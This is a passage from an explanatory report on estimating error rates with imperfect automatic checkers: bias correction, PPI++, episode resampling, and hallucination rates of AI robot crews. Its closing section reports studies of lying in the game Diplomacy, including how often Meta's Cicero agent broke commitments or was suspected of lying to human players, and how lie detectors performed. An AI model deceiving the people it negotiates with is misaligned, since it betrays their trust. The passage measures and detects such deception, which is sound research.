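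More than half of the variance in this example comes from the specificity, because most claims are true and even a small rate of false alarms adds up. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, such as ten cases of each kind, to decide how many more of each to collect. The best split of 300 labels here would be about 250 true claims and 50 false ones. An evaluator who also wants to know whether to trust individual verdicts of "false" will need more than 50 false claims.

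Edwards and colleagues give an example of how too few labels can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people known not to have HIV.

### When the correction makes things worse

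The formula can produce impossible rates. If the same checker flagged only 3% of the claims in another test, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. A checker with 95% specificity should flag about 5% of claims even if all of them are true, so its error rates must have been different in that test, or the sample was too small. If a checker flags true and false claims equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

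Cases in which the answer looks reasonable are more worrying. Suppose 10% of the claims made by each of two robots, A and B, are false, and the checker catches 90% of these. The checker also wrongly flags 2% of the true claims from A, which writes short sentences, and 8% of those from B, which writes long ones. It will then report false rates of 10.8% for A and 16.2% for B. Correcting both with an average specificity of 95% gives 6.8% and 13.2%, which widens the gap from 5.4 to 6.4 percentage points even though the robots are equally accurate.

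Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, Mistral Large's quality as a judge was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse a comparison, with a confidence interval that firmly supported the wrong model.

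QUACK's comparison of crews may have a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro crews made more spatial errors than Claude Opus 4.7 crews, but if GPT-5.5 parses Gemini's statements less accurately than Claude's, some of that gap could come from extraction errors. Annotators would have to check enough claims from each model to rule this out.

Evaluators who can label some of each agent's claims have a safer option. Fiedler finds that a method called PPI++ copes better with weak judges. It starts from the human labels and uses the checker only to adjust them:

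estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate in the labelled sample),

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If annotators mark 12% of a random sample false, and the checker flags 17% of that sample but 15% of all claims, the sample probably contains slightly too many false claims. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 12 − 0.7 × 2 = 10.6%.

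All of these methods treat the human label as correct, but it may be wrong. *From Alarms to Probabilities* uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to account for errors by human reviewers of industrial vibration recordings. It assumes they wrongly flag 5–10% of normal recordings in easy groups and 15–30% in a group with many hard cases. In a blind test of the hardest cases, they wrongly flagged 58%. In robots' messages, "just now" is harder to check than a room name, so annotators' error rates should also vary by type of claim.

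### Resampling whole episodes

The intervals so far treat every claim as an independent piece of evidence. Claims from one episode usually aren't. If A misremembers the layout of the house, it may get every location wrong until the episode ends. Resampling whole episodes, a form of the bootstrap, takes account of this:

1. Draw as many episodes as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
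2. Keep all the claims and human labels from each drawn episode together, and recalculate the score, including any correction. If the labels came from separate episodes, resample those separately.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In the earlier test of the two robots, 72 of 90 checkable claims (80%) were true. If the claims were independent, the interval would be about 72–88%. Suppose instead that they came from ten episodes of nine claims each, and that all 18 false claims were in two of the episodes. Resampling episodes then gives an interval of 50–100%, which is wider because the test contains only ten independent episodes.

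Yuan and colleagues started games between different models from the same 30 random seeds, so games with the same seed share their starting conditions. For each crew model, they resampled the seeds 20,000 times, keeping all three games from a seed together. The resulting intervals for spatial hallucination are 8.9–14.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 crews, 13.6–19.2% for GPT-5.5 and 14.6–20.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

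These intervals cover variation between games but not errors in extraction, which may matter more. When GPT-5.5 played both sides, the interval was 9.0–15.9%, but changing the extractor moved the rate to 21.4%. The 223 validation claims are also clustered, since they came from only 20 statements. All three missed claims could have been in one confusing statement, in which case the interval for recall is too narrow.

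### Lies, suspicions and broken promises in Diplomacy

Human labels can also disagree with an automatic check because the two measure different things. The clearest examples come from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can easily make promises and often gain by breaking them.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) ran 24 games between people and Cicero, an agent from Meta that negotiates in English. Human players labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked whether they thought each message they received was a lie. Separately, a parser turned messages into lists of promised moves, and a program reported a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the sender's final orders.

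The games produced 27,665 messages, 7,395 of them from people. Senders marked 318 messages as lies, and receivers suspected 1,167. People sent 2,276 of the messages to each other. Senders marked 45 of these as lies and receivers suspected 162, but only five were in both groups, compared with about three expected by chance.

Experts then labelled several samples. Kappa in the table follows from the published counts:

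| Labels compared | Messages | Both "lie" | Only the first | Only the second | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and expert | 4,792 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 99.4% | 0.59 |
| Sender and expert | 1,611 | 3 | 72 | 13 | 94.7% | 0.05 |
| Receiver and expert | 1,868 | 5 | 284 | 7 | 84.4% | 0.02 |
| Receiver and sender (both human) | 2,276 | 5 | 157 | 40 | 91.3% | 0.02 |

The program agreed with the experts on 99.4% of messages, but the experts judged only 20 of the 39 messages it flagged to be lies. Its precision was 51%, with a confidence interval of roughly 36–66%. It flagged 20 of the 28 messages the experts judged to be lies, or 71%.

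Many of the false alarms came from the parser. In one exchange, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia, and Italy replied that it would retreat "if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia, and the program reported a broken commitment when Italy didn't go there. The parser also sometimes recorded made-up moves when a player wrote only "Sure". The program missed some lies because they weren't about moves, such as false offers of an alliance.

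Some disagreements did not come from a parsing error or any other mistake. In one case, Germany asked France to keep out of Burgundy, and France agreed, labelled its own message as true and then moved into Burgundy. France may have meant it at the time, and the sender's label records what France intended, while the program records what it did.

Whether Cicero or people look less honest depends on the measure. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. By the program's count, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, and people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. At such low rates, the program's errors matter. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest messages in the expert sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction raises the rate between people only slightly, to 1.6%, but lowers the rate between copies of Cicero from 0.58% to 0.25%. The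 false alarm rate is based on 19 messages, so the corrected rate between copies could be zero. The correction also assumes that the parser misreads Cicero and people equally often, which nobody has established.

A later study shows how much of lying a check of moves can't reach. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used 17,289 messages from 12 older games between people. Senders had marked 842 of them as lies, and a keyword search classed only 286 of these as being about moves. (Not every message in this collection has a label. *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a lie detector on it, sensibly treats the unlabelled ones as a mixture of lies and truths.)

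The detector in this study uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is. It asks whether an offer would tempt the receiver, hurt the receiver if the sender broke it, and benefit the sender. A classifier combines the answers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it compared with a language model judge, Llama 3.1 8B, as follows:

| | Precision | Recall |
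|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Detector with hand-corrected parses | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Language model judge | 9.5% | 55.1% |

The judge flagged 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was barely better than the roughly 8% expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of the messages were lies. Of the 20 messages the detector flagged, 19 were lies, which gives a precision of 95% with a confidence interval from 75% to almost 100%. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that could be turned into moves, so even a perfect parser would have left them undetected.

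The researchers also ran the detector on a much larger collection of games that had no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of those. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95%, because the reviewers decided whether the sender's orders matched the proposal, whereas the earlier labels recorded whether the sender meant to lie. The reviewers also saw only flagged messages, so they could measure precision but not recall. If 5% of all messages in the larger collection were lies, as in the older games, the detector found only about a fifth of them.
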